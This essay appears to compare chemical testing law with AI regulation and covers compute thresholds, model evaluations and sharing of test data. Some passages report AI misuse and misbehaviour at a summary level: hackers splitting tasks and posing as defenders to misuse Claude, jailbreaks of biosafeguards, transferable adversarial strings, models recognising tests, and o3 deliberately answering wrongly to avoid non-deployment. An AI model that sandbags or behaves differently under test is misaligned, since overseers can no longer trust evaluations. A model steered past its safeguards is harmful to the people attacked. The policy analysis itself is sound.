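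Companies can run the tests for the two lower bands without asking anyone. For the higher bands, a company that lacks a study puts a testing proposal in its dossier, as the Northern Irish safety regulator HSENI explains. ECHA can accept, change or reject the proposal. If it involves vertebrates, ECHA first publishes it and gives outsiders 45 days to send in data that might make the study unnecessary. A full reproductive study uses more than a thousand rats, and a company that ran the wrong version would have killed them and would still have to run the right one.

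Despite the slogan "no data, no market", this prior check lets companies sell a chemical before some of its test data exist. A dossier counts as complete with a testing proposal in place of the results, so a company can sell thousands of tonnes a year while ECHA considers the plan and a laboratory runs the tests. Results from the most informative tests on the highest-volume chemicals may therefore arrive years after sales began.

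### No minimum under TSCA

The American act does not tie testing duties for new chemicals to tonnage, and companies submit whatever test results they already have. The EPA can ask for more, but GAO counted only about 300 testing agreements among more than 45,000 notices from 1979 to 2005. Some EPA orders set thresholds for individual chemicals, requiring toxicity tests once production reached a specified volume.

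Even when the EPA did ask, it usually asked for less testing than Europe did. For new chemicals that companies expected to make in large volumes, GAO counted up to 13 health and environmental effects that the tests might cover, compared with 31 in Europe for chemicals at 100 tonnes or more.

The EPA also tried a voluntary program in which test results, rather than tonnage, determined whether a chemical needed more testing. In 2000 it picked 23 chemicals to which children were likely to be exposed and asked companies for basic data, with two further tiers of tests to follow if the first left questions open. Companies sponsored 20 of the chemicals. By 2007 the EPA had decided that five of them needed more data. The sponsor of one had agreed to supply it, the sponsor of two others had declined because it had stopped making them, and the sponsor of the last two was undecided. The design was sensible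 because it reserved the expensive tests for chemicals about which the cheaper ones had raised doubts, but it produced little because companies could leave at that point.

The American approach costs little and lets scientists concentrate on chemicals that look dangerous. But predictions based on similar molecules are weakest for effects nobody suspects, which is where a fixed minimum set of tests is useful.

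### What the ladder costs and what it buys

The European Commission forecast the cost of registration before REACH became law, and later studies estimated what companies had paid or would pay. The figures below come from the *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) and its annexes. The forecast in the second row is the predicted cost per substance multiplied by the number of substances.

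| Band, in tonnes a year | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | €1.15 billion | €2.1 billion |
| 100 to 1,000 | about €580 million | €459 million |
| 10 to 100 | €581 million | up to €1.14 billion |
| 1 to 10 | €295 million | €228 million |

The later estimates add up to about €3.9 billion, about 50 percent more than the forecast. That total is probably too high. The first row includes payments between companies for existing test results, which cost the industry as a whole nothing. The survey behind that row gave a range of €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion. The estimate for 10 to 100 tonnes assumes that regulators would accept few predictions in place of tests. After removing the payments between companies, the European Commission put the overrun for the two highest bands at about 35 percent.

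Registering a substance at the 2013 deadline, which covered 100 to 1,000 tonnes, cost about €153,000 on average, with a range of €543 to €666,000. Testing made up less than a quarter of the total, and paperwork, fees and negotiating joint files made up most of the rest. Companies paid for some tests later, after ECHA approved their testing proposals or found gaps in their data. The Commission estimates that ECHA's 1,907 demands for the most important missing data between 2009 and 2016 cost companies around €200 million, or roughly €105,000 per demand.

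Cefic's *Registering Low Molecular Weight Polymers* (2025) gives much higher figures for a group of substances that REACH still exempts. Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, expects registration to cost an average of €1 million per dossier, up to €4.4 million at high tonnage, and more than €30 billion in all. It has an obvious interest in a high estimate, but polymers may well cost more than average to register because companies would have to generate most of the data from scratch.

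The evidence on innovation is mostly companies' own opinions. In the survey for the European Commission's *Monitoring Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), 35 percent of firms said that REACH had harmed their capacity to innovate and 11 percent said it had helped. Nearly a third had moved research staff to compliance work. About half saw no effect on how long it took to bring a product to market, while 15 percent reported delays of six months or more. But 23 percent had launched new products or services because of what they learned in registering.

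Counts of new substances suggest a milder effect. Companies registered 1,745 in roughly the first nine years of REACH, or about 195 a year, compared with about 135 a year under the earlier European law. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but REACH's higher threshold should, if anything, have lowered the count. ECHA found no sign that REACH had worsened the earlier trend, and these numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that testing duties stifled European chemistry.

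Small firms paid 5 to 25 percent more per substance than large ones in 2013, depending on the tonnage band, partly because they were learning the system. The burden is heaviest for companies with many low-volume products. Small Italian dye makers, some with hundreds of dyes each, warned that they could not afford access to other companies' data. Companies withdrew some substances, mainly specialties with small tonnages and thin margins, but the Commission found no major harm to the European market as a whole.

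The benefits are much harder to measure. Before REACH passed, the Commission estimated the gain to human health at around €50 billion over thirty years, in a scenario where the law cut the EU's total burden of disease by about 0.1 percent. Nobody has measured whether that happened. The 2018 review repeats the figure and acknowledges that the data needed to check it are largely missing. It does report some indirect signs of benefit. Of the companies surveyed, 53 percent had improved their handling of risks at work. In a sample of about 7,700 substances, the number that companies themselves labelled as causing skin allergies more than doubled between 2005 and 2016. A new EU labelling law took effect in the same period, so these changes cannot all be attributed to REACH.

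ECHA's *Costs and benefits of REACH restrictions* finds that restrictions bring at least four times as much benefit as they cost, with health gains of about €2.1 billion a year. This is better evidence, but it concerns bans and limits, and testing deserves a share of the credit only where the new data led to the restriction. The Commission forecast total costs of €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion. Even at the top of that range, the health scenario would have to overstate the benefits nearly tenfold before the law's costs exceeded them. It could be that far off, since little evidence supports it, but the more modest claim that registration has probably paid for itself seems fair.

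### What makes a test count

A testing duty is of little use if each company can invent its own test. REACH requires companies to use recognised methods, most of which come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The OECD's test guidelines, first published in 1981, specify details such as the species, the number of animals in each group, how to choose the doses, how long the study lasts and which organs to examine. Two laboratories that follow the guideline for a 90-day study in rats should produce results that a third party can compare.

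A second set of rules, known as good laboratory practice, governs the laboratory. A named director is responsible for each study, a separate quality unit checks the work, the laboratory archives its raw data, and government inspectors visit. US officials wrote the first such rules in the 1970s after they found that Industrial Bio-Test, then one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had falsified studies.

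Together these allow a third arrangement, the mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one participating country tests a chemical by an OECD guideline and under good laboratory practice, the authorities in the others must accept the study. A company can run one cancer study instead of four, and the OECD estimates that the arrangement saves more than €300 million a year. Each country can still draw its own conclusions from the data.

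AI has no equivalent to this. Developers face overlapping duties in the EU, California, Illinois and soon New York, so they would save effort if all four agreed to accept the same sound evaluation. That agreement would first need a shared test method. OECD guidelines often take years to negotiate, which suits a rat study that laboratories will run for decades, but a hacking test can become too easy within months. A workable AI version would probably standardize the parts that change slowly, such as who may run a test, what records they keep and how much effort they must spend, and let the test questions change.

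### Compute thresholds

| Training computation | Jurisdiction | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²³ operations | EU | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training content |
| Above 10²⁵ operations | EU | The same, plus notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Above 10²⁶ operations | California; New York from 2027 | Publication duties and incident reports, with risk frameworks for developers with revenue above $500 million |

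The Commission uses the lowest figure as a guide to which models are general-purpose, and applies it only to models that can generate language, or images or video from text.

The highest AI compute threshold is a thousand times the lowest, the same ratio as between REACH's 1,000-tonne and 1-tonne thresholds. REACH specifies which studies a chemical company must provide once it passes 100 tonnes, whereas an AI developer that passes 10²⁵ operations must evaluate its model by current methods but largely chooses which ones.

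Tonnage and training computation also stand for different things. Risk depends on how harmful a product can be (hazard) and how much of it reaches people (exposure). Tonnage is a rough proxy for exposure, and REACH uses it to decide how thoroughly a company must investigate hazard. Training computation is a proxy for capability, which is closer to hazard, and does not measure exposure. A model with a billion users and one with a hundred face the same duties if they took the same computation to train. The EU act makes a small allowance for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold on several grounds, including wide use, which the act presumes at 10,000 registered business users.

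A chemical's tonnage grows as it sells. A company that sells a few tonnes of a new solvent does only the cheap tests, and by the time it owes the expensive ones, it has customers to pay for them. An AI developer trains its model before the first sale, so duties based on training computation apply before it has that revenue. This timing is right for preventing misuse of a very capable model, since one user may be enough to cause the harm.

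A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date, unlike a tonnage threshold. Ten tonnes of a solvent expose about as many people now as in 2007, but developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, has estimated that the computation needed falls by roughly a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched three years later with about 3.7 × 10²³, far below the threshold. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act, and California's technology department must recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027.

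### Two products under the line

Suppose five firms each make 9 tonnes of the same solvent a year. Each is in the lowest band, so none has to provide a 28-day study or a safety report, although together they make 45 tonnes. A single firm making all 45 tonnes would have to provide both. This can happen without any firm trying to avoid these duties, and avoidance is probably seldom the cause, since only a minority of firms in the Commission's survey had cut production to save on registration.

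ECHA holds all five dossiers and can add up the tonnages. Under REACH, it must consider the combined tonnage when it picks substances for closer evaluation, after which authorities can demand more data. This remedy is slow and depends on officials choosing this solvent from thousands of substances. A rule that set the band by combined tonnage would be simple to write, but a firm's duties could then increase because a competitor expanded.

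Several chemicals can also each stay within their own limits and together exceed a safe total. The Brussels Times reported a proposal by chemists who want regulators to account for this by treating exposure as filling a "risk cup".

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If it trains the model further with another 2 × 10²⁴, the heavier duties apply, because the Commission counts later training as well as the main run. If it instead gives the model better tools and prompts, the total doesn't change. Most of the techniques in the survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. With such a technique, the developer's model would perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the threshold.

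Both products are at about four and a half times the threshold that should have applied to them. The solvent is missed because nobody adds up figures that an authority already has. The model is missed because the relevant figure does not exist until someone tests the model, and the rule for deciding who must test uses a different figure. The EU can designate a model below the threshold, but this helps only if officials have some reason to suspect the model.

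### When capability comes from elsewhere

Pre-training is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In January 2025, Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that almost every frontier rule assumes that more pre-training is the main route to more capability. This assumption had served regulators well because it let them forecast roughly what a training run would produce, watch a few companies that bought huge numbers of chips, and leave everyone else alone.

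Developers were then reporting smaller gains from scale, possibly because good training text was running out, while "reasoning" models improved by spending more computation on each answer. If pre-training reached a limit, Caputo expected many companies to reach it, since chips would get cheaper and the leaders would no longer need so many. Regulators would then have many developers to oversee just as the sources of progress became harder to identify. He called this one possible future, and thought companies would look for new ways to turn computation into capability.

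Part of his worry soon proved right. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was more capable than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but which Epoch AI estimated had taken less computation to train. By that estimate, a ladder based on training computation alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

Caputo proposes counting all the computation used to develop and run a model, and having cloud companies report customers who spend unusual amounts on running one. As he admits, this means learning what customers are doing, and it would fail if dangerous uses turned out to be cheap. He also suggests stricter duties for models trained on sensitive data, such as biological data. This idea is more promising and has a precedent in REACH, which gave known carcinogens the earliest deadline even at one tonne a year. He rejects controls on research ideas, except in very narrow cases, because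 ideas leak and the controls would invite abuse.

Lawmakers have since partly fixed how computation is counted. Caputo doubted that the EU act's phrase about cumulative training computation covered reasoning models, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 include later training and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Neither the guidelines nor SB 53 counts the computation a model uses while it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in yearly research spending avoids this problem because companies spend money on whichever input matters at the time.

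### Can evaluations do the work of toxicity tests?

In a 90-day study, technicians give groups of rats no dose or a low, medium or high dose, and then examine them. Suppose the highest dose that does no harm is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Toxicologists commonly divide this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives a limit of 0.5. If workers absorb 0.1, their exposure is a fifth of the limit. Each step is crude and open to dispute, but together they produce a number that can be compared with people's actual exposure.

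A model evaluation also produces a number, but nobody knows what to divide it by. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical virology questions. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. So the model has knowledge that would be useful in a laboratory. But how much it raises an amateur's chance of growing a dangerous virus also depends on equipment, manual skill and persistence, which the test does not measure.

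Evaluators also disagree on how to run the tests. The developer usually sets the tools, the time and the number of attempts, and each choice can change the result. Murphy and Matthews (2026) observe in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that current industry methods rely heavily on subjective judgment. Even perfect tests of a model may be too narrow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that model evaluations cannot by themselves prevent harm where people use AI, because much depends on the organisation around the system. Chemical law requires an exposure estimate for each use for a similar reason, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all of its uses.

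Deliberate misuse fits the toxicological pattern worst. A dose-response curve works because bodies react to a substance in a broadly regular way, whereas attackers adapt. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group, which it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The hackers split the operation into tasks that looked harmless and told the model that it was doing defensive work for a security firm. If testers had asked Claude directly to break into those organisations, it might have refused. The amount of use is also a poor guide to harm, since a billion ordinary conversations may do less damage than one by a competent attacker.

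The closest equivalent to a dose is the effort an attacker needs to get past a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that its experts took about ten minutes to find a general method for bypassing one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The institute found such a method for every system it tested, so effort measures how much a safeguard slows attackers but doesn't establish a safe level. Different testers can still measure and compare effort, and a future test guideline could reasonably start from it.

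Unlike a chemical, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13 percent of conversations run by an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, bad behaviour rose somewhat in some of the tests. The same month, OpenAI and Apollo Research described a test in which o3 read that models scoring above 50 percent in chemistry would not be deployed, and deliberately answered some questions wrongly. They also trained o3 against covert rule-breaking, which cut the rate from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but they could not tell how much of the drop came from the model noticing tests more often.

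The researchers built these situations to provoke the behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The behaviour is still a serious problem for a testing law, because a model that detects a test will tend to look safer than it is, and running more tests does not correct for that. Evidence of dangerous abilities is more reliable than evidence of good conduct. If a model writes a working attack program, it has the ability, whether or not it detected the test.

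The AI tests also leave out harm that builds up gradually, which chemical tests cover. Toxicologists test both single large doses and small daily ones, but California's law concerns catastrophes from a single incident, and AI evaluators mostly look for the equivalent of acute poisoning. In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, technology policy researcher Miranda Bogen (2026) asks for more attention to cumulative harm. Bogen gives the example of software that ranks certain job applicants slightly lower every time. No single decision looks like an injury, but the effect adds up as surely as if the software had rejected them outright.

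Evaluations can still show that a hazard exists, and they are cheap enough to use in deciding which models need more expensive tests. A better system of testing duties for AI would use computation only to choose which models take a short standard set of evaluations, and would use the results to decide which need long trials with human participants and outside testers. REACH uses results this way in its highest band, where earlier findings can trigger a cancer study. The EPA's programme for children's chemicals shows that the later steps must be compulsory.

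### Assessing a risk and accepting it

Bogen focuses mainly on an older dispute about how to use tests with uncertain results. By the late 1970s, American agencies were reaching very different estimates of the danger of the same chemicals from the same studies, because they made different assumptions about low doses. Industry and public interest groups both sued. Congress asked for a solution, and in 1983 the National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book because of its cover.

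It divided risk assessment into four stages: identifying the hazard, working out how harm varies with dose, estimating exposure, and combining these into a statement of the risk and its uncertainty. It separated assessment from risk management, which is deciding what to do about the risk. Bogen explains that if the two are mixed, officials may bend the assessment to suit a policy they already favour, or present a political choice as if science had dictated it. European law has a similar division. Before the EU restricts a chemical, one ECHA committee gives an opinion on the risk and another on the costs and benefits, and then the Commission decides.

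The separation did not end the disputes, because the assessment itself involves policy choices. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its safe daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of effects on immune cells in mice. Germany's risk assessment institute reviewed the evidence and set a level a thousand times higher than the European one. Each had to decide which effects matter and how to extrapolate them from mice to people, and no experiment settles those questions. The EPA made a similar choice when it assumed that workers wear no protective equipment, and it lost a court case over that assumption this September.

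Bogen concludes that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the result. She points to a May 2025 executive order that, without citing new evidence, directed the American nuclear regulator to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. She also describes an internal EPA memo that directed staff to stop using the EPA's long-standing programme of toxicity assessments and moved the work to the agency's policy offices.

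In AI, assessing risk and deciding whether it is acceptable are hardly separate steps. A developer chooses the evaluations, interprets the scores and decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, often in a single document. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, which at least makes the decision visible, but signatories write the criteria themselves, as developers do under SB 53. The public can read that a model is "safe to release" without learning whether the tests found little danger or the company accepted a high level of risk.

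The Red Book's division would help even without a new agency. A law could require a developer to publish, separately from its test results, the default assumptions behind them, the level of risk it accepted and the name of the person who accepted it. Outsiders could then dispute the evidence and the tolerance for risk separately. Ralph Nader, whom Bogen quotes, warned that ever finer risk assessment can become a permanent excuse for delay, and an AI law that waited for agreed methods would create such an excuse. The rule about accepting a risk does not need to wait, because a company can state how much risk it will tolerate while scientists still disagree about how to measure it.

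Bogen acknowledges that her analogy is imperfect. The set of chemicals is fairly finite, while developers keep producing models, and a small change can alter how safe a model is. Restricting systems that produce text also raises questions of free expression that restricting solvents does not. The first difference weakens any tiered scheme that tests a product only once. The second matters most when a government decides whether to accept a risk, because deciding which models are too dangerous also means deciding, to some extent, what people may ask and read. That is a reason to keep the decision public and open to challenge, and an equally strong reason not to leave it to the developer.

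## Sharing test data between companies

More than 400 companies registered ethanol under REACH. If each had run its own tests, the total cost would have multiplied without adding to what was known about ethanol. REACH therefore requires companies that register the same substance to share the test results and the cost of the tests.

### One substance, one registration

Each substance has a single registration, which every company that makes or imports it must join. One company, the lead registrant, files the shared part of the dossier, which is mostly test results on hazards. The others refer to that part and add their own information, such as tonnage and uses. To rely on the shared studies, a company usually buys a letter of access, which gives it the right to cite them without owning them.

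Companies that pre-registered an old substance in 2008 automatically joined a substance information exchange forum with everyone else who had pre-registered it. Most forums had four to nine registrants, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015). Often a few active companies formed a consortium, wrote the dossier and sold letters of access to the rest. The forums closed on June 1, 2018, after the last registration deadline. Since then, a new registrant has had to ask ECHA whether anyone has already registered its substance, and ECHA puts the new registrant in touch with those who have.

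The duty to share is strictest for tests on vertebrate animals, which companies may not repeat. A newcomer must ask for the existing study, and both sides must make every effort to agree on terms. ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* (2022) adds that nobody may profit from the exchange, and that twelve years after a company submits a study, other companies can use it for free in their registrations.

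### Splitting the cost of a study

REACH required only that cost sharing be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory. After two registration deadlines, officials concluded that data sharing had fallen short of expectations and that small firms had suffered most. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) therefore set more precise rules. Companies must list the cost of each study and of administration, and a firm pays only for what its own registration requires. Every agreement must provide for refunds when new firms join, though the parties to an older agreement can waive this unanimously. If the firms cannot agree on a formula for sharing costs, they pay equal shares.

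Suppose five firms make 2,000, 1,000, 200, 20 and 2 tonnes of a solvent a year, and the largest owns a 90-day rat study worth €210,000. REACH requires that study only from 100 tonnes, so the two smallest firms owe nothing for it. The other three can split the cost equally or by volume:

| Yearly output | Equal shares | Equal share per tonne | Shares by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tonnes | €70,000 | €35 | €131,250 |
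| 1,000 tonnes | €70,000 | €70 | €65,625 |
| 200 tonnes | €70,000 | €350 | €13,125 |

With equal shares, the owner collects €70,000 from each of the other two and covers the remaining €70,000 itself. If a fourth firm later registers 150 tonnes, the equal share falls to €52,500. The newcomer pays that amount, and the other three get back €17,500 each.

If the firms split the cost of the test data equally, the 200-tonne firm pays ten times as much per tonne as the largest firm. If they split it by volume, each pays about €66 a tonne, but they must reveal their output to competitors, which can breach competition law. They can avoid this by using broad volume ranges or by giving their figures to an independent trustee.

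Administrative costs were a heavier burden on small firms than the cost of the studies. The Commission's study modelled a forum with the same five sizes of firm and total costs of €200,000, of which €110,000 was administrative. Split equally, the administrative costs came to €22,000 per firm, or €11 per tonne for the largest and €11,000 per tonne for the smallest. In response, the 2016 rules also limited each firm's share of administrative costs to those relevant to its own registration.

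Many groups also charged latecomers about 10 percent more for each year after the first registration, although inflation in those years never exceeded 3.1 percent. As a result, some firms paid almost as much in 2013 for access to the data required for 100 to 1,000 tonnes as the largest producers had paid in 2010 for the full set.

### Disputes and opt-outs

A company that cannot get fair terms can ask ECHA for permission to rely on existing studies without the owner's consent. Andrew Fasey, then a member of ECHA's Board of Appeal, and Luca Bolzonello wrote in 2020 that ECHA used to base this decision on how hard each side had tried to reach agreement, but that the board had since tied it to the terms on offer. The board has also ruled that yearly surcharges are unfair because they do not reflect actual costs.

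Fasey and Bolzonello also wrote that an owner of test data can use the ban on repeating animal tests to overcharge newcomers or keep them off the market. They added that if ECHA automatically granted permission to use the data, newcomers would have little reason to offer a fair price.

ECHA lists 59 decisions for 2017 and 2018, of which 43 favoured the company seeking access. Another ECHA list, up to September 2022, has 23 decisions, 19 of them favourable. But eight of those cases ended without a final permission because the claimant did not prove payment or the dispute was withdrawn. Many claimants complained that the data owner had not explained its costs or had not replied at all.

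The 82 decisions, few compared with nearly 90,000 registrations, understate the problem, because the Commission's study found that many small firms considered a formal challenge too much trouble. At least 70 percent of the national authorities and of the trade associations in its survey had heard complaints about poor communication in the forums. The Rose Sheet's *Never Mind IUCLID* reports that a study for ECHA found that costs had led small firms to consider dropping products or cutting output to avoid registration.

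A company can also opt out of some or all of the shared data if joining would be disproportionately expensive, would expose confidential information, or would commit it to studies it disagrees with. It remains part of the same registration and still may not repeat animal tests. Of the 46 firms in the Commission's survey that had opted out, 11 of the 23 large ones cited cost and 10 of the 23 smaller ones cited confidentiality. More than half of the 46 gave other reasons, some of which suggested that the firm had misunderstood the rules.

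Most of these disputes were about price. REACH's pricing rules were vague for its first eight years, and a clear formula from the start would probably have prevented many of them.

### The High Production Volume Challenge

In 1998 the EPA asked American companies to do voluntarily much of what REACH later required. Its High Production Volume Challenge covered about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. A company or consortium that sponsored a chemical promised to summarise the existing data and fill the gaps, with final results due by the end of 2004.

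Competitors did cooperate without a mandate. EPA's *Voluntary Chemical Sponsorships* reports that companies sponsored over 2,200 chemicals, and an early EPA count included 187 consortia. But many companies delivered their data late or not at all. *High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison 2007) found final data sets for only 40 percent of the original chemicals two and a half years after the deadline. Sponsors had proposed new tests for fewer than 10 percent of the required data items and otherwise relied on old studies, estimates and comparisons with similar chemicals. Denison worked for the campaign group Environmental Defense, but he credited the Challenge with producing basic data on more chemicals, in less time, than any earlier effort.

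GAO told the Senate in 2006 that over 200 chemicals had no sponsor. The EPA had planned to order tests on these "orphans," but by July 2007 it had done so for only 16 of 265. To order a test, it first had to make findings about risk or exposure, the same requirement that had led it to turn to volunteers. Environmental Defense Fund (2012) noted that the agency had dropped some orphans from its testing rules because it had too little evidence that people were exposed to them. In 2013 a federal committee that selects chemicals for testing took 98 orphans off its priority list, according to EPA's *Seventy-Second Report of the TSCA Interagency Testing Committee* (2013).

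The EPA used the data it did receive to rank chemicals for further attention, in a programme that it replaced in 2009. The Challenge also had no way to add chemicals that later passed a million pounds a year. There were nearly 600 of these, and companies sponsored only 40 percent of them under a follow-up scheme run by the industry.

A company that ignored the Challenge could keep selling while its competitors paid for data. REACH did not allow this. This difference probably explains more of the two results than any difference in the companies' willingness to cooperate.

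### Secrecy claims

Under the original TSCA, companies could mark information as confidential when they filed it, and the EPA generally had to keep it secret unless it successfully challenged the claim. EPA officials told GAO that about 95 percent of notices for new chemicals contained something marked confidential. A single item was enough for a notice to count, so the figure does not measure how much of the information was secret. Some claims were reasonable, since a competitor that learned the identity of a new molecule could copy it.

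GAO noted in 2013 that the EPA did not routinely check confidentiality claims, so nobody knows how many were justified. A 1992 EPA study had found that unjustified claims were widespread, yet the agency challenged only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those. Making a claim cost companies almost nothing, while checking one took EPA staff time, so companies had a strong incentive to claim too much.

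The law also stopped the EPA from sharing confidential data with state agencies and foreign governments, even when they wanted it for emergency planning or their own safety assessments. A study by Illinois with the EPA and chemical companies showed how this data could help states. Illinois officials used TSCA data to identify toxic substances that emergency crews should know about. They also found companies that appeared to have given the EPA information that they were legally required to give the state but had not. Canada's law already allowed officials to share confidential data with governments that agreed to protect it, and American industry representatives told GAO that they would accept a similar rule.

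The 2016 amendments fixed much of this. Companies must now justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and most claims lapse after ten years unless the company renews them. The EPA can also share confidential data with states that agree to protect it.

California's SB 53 lets AI developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is better than the original TSCA, but the law sets up no routine review of the justifications. McKernon and colleagues propose a confidential registry of AI models, and want governments to exchange information quickly across borders after an extreme event. TSCA's history suggests that legislators should write the terms of that exchange into law beforehand, because officials may otherwise find during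 an emergency that they have no power to share.

### What AI developers can share

REACH can make companies share test results because a result for a chemical applies no matter which company makes it. If one company's ethanol irritates the eyes, so does its competitor's. A frontier model usually has one developer, and testing one company's model reveals little about another's, so OpenAI and Google would each have to run just as many tests if they pooled their evaluation results.

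Sharing data to avoid repeated tests is also less valuable for AI, because AI tests don't use animals and a second team may find what the first one missed. Under REACH, a mistake in a shared study goes into every registrant's dossier.

But developers do share some problems. All of them need reliable test methods, and a good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack works on any company's model. They also need threat models, which set out step by step how someone might cause a particular harm and where AI could help. Building one for a biological weapon takes specialists whom few companies employ, and most of the steps are the same whichever model the attacker uses.

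Incident reports can help other companies quickly. A hacking group that loses its account with one developer can open another elsewhere the same day, so warning competitors may be more useful than the ban. Developers in California must report serious incidents to the state, but the law does not require them to tell one another.

Safeguard failures may be the most useful thing for AI companies to share, because a method that defeats one company's safeguards often works on others. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made open models answer harmful requests. The same strings worked on commercial models that the researchers could not inspect, at rates from about 2 percent for Claude 2 to nearly 90 percent for GPT-3.5. A developer that learns of such an attack can test its own model within hours.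 Chemical companies have less reason to hurry, because a newly discovered chemical hazard does not attract many people trying to exploit it.

### One model, many hosts

The closest AI equivalent of a chemical that many companies sell is an open-weight model that many companies run for customers. Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller cloud companies have all offered Llama 3.1 405B. Since these companies all start with the same parameters, one good evaluation of the model's abilities would serve all of them, except where a host has compressed the model enough to change how it behaves.

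A joint file for such a model could work much as joint files do under REACH. The hosts would share the cost of testing what the model can do, and each would separately describe its own content filters, monitoring and customers. A host that joined later would pay its share, and the others would get refunds.

At present hosts have little reason to share test data, because the EU AI Act puts the main duties on the provider, who is normally the developer. But under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the provider. Several companies could then owe the same documentation for the same parameters, and the act doesn't require them to work together.

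Joint registration would be a sensible addition for these cases. The companies could pay for new evaluations together, but they could not fill every gap, because only the original developer knows what data it used for training.

### Sharing so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes papers on testing and safety practices. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Those are the right subjects to share, but outsiders cannot see how much the members exchange. As with the High Production Volume Challenge, developers can also stay out, and xAI and the leading Chinese companies were not members when the agreement was announced.

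Government AI safety institutes can pool their methods even when the companies they test do not trust each other. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in late 2024. That November, an international network of institutes held its first joint exercise, on Llama 3.1 405B, to learn how testers in different countries could run the same evaluations. An open-weight model suits this because every institute can run its own copy.

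In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards outside the models relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than Claude models did, while OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in most tests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

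In this exchange, two companies tested models that their developers had already tested, which is the kind of repetition REACH tries to prevent. The repetition was useful because each company used tests the other had not designed. The results are still weak evidence about which company's models are safer, because each company had developed its tests while working on its own models. All the models were already on sale, so the tests could not affect the decision to release them.

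The two companies were still rivals. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety testing. When access is voluntary, a company can also pull out of testing that it finds embarrassing.

### Antitrust, security and free-riding

Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious when competitors meet to discuss their products. To address this, REACH has companies share technical data on a substance's properties but bars them from sharing information about production capacity, sales and market shares. AI developers could likewise share attack methods and test designs without discussing prices, customers or release dates. Congress set a precedent in 2015, when it gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats.

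An agreement between companies to delay dangerous models is harder to defend, because it restricts what customers can buy, and a regulator should make that decision. Established companies could also use a shared standard against newcomers, as some owners of chemical data used their prices. Under REACH, any company that needs the data can get it for a share of its actual cost, and an authority can overrule an owner who refuses. The same rule would also work well for AI companies.

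The security objection to sharing test data is stronger for AI than for chemicals, because a detailed threat model for a biological weapon could serve as instructions, while a rat study is of little use to a criminal. The more companies hold such a threat model, the more likely it is to leak, and developers in rival countries may not want to share it at all. Software companies handle a similar problem by telling the maker of a flawed program first and publishing the details after the maker has had time to fix it. Developers could do the same with attacks on safeguards, though this works badly for open-weight models because the developer cannot fix downloaded copies. The most dangerous threat models should probably stay with government institutes, which could build tests from them and give developers only the results.

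Free-riding is the problem chemical law has the most experience with. Preparing shared data takes work, and most companies would prefer someone else to do it. In the Commission's study, 60 of 97 responding firms did not expect to be lead registrant in any forum for the 2018 deadline. REACH could tolerate this because the passive firms still had to pay to sell their products. The Challenge could not make anyone pay, so it was left with "orphan" chemicals that no company sponsored.

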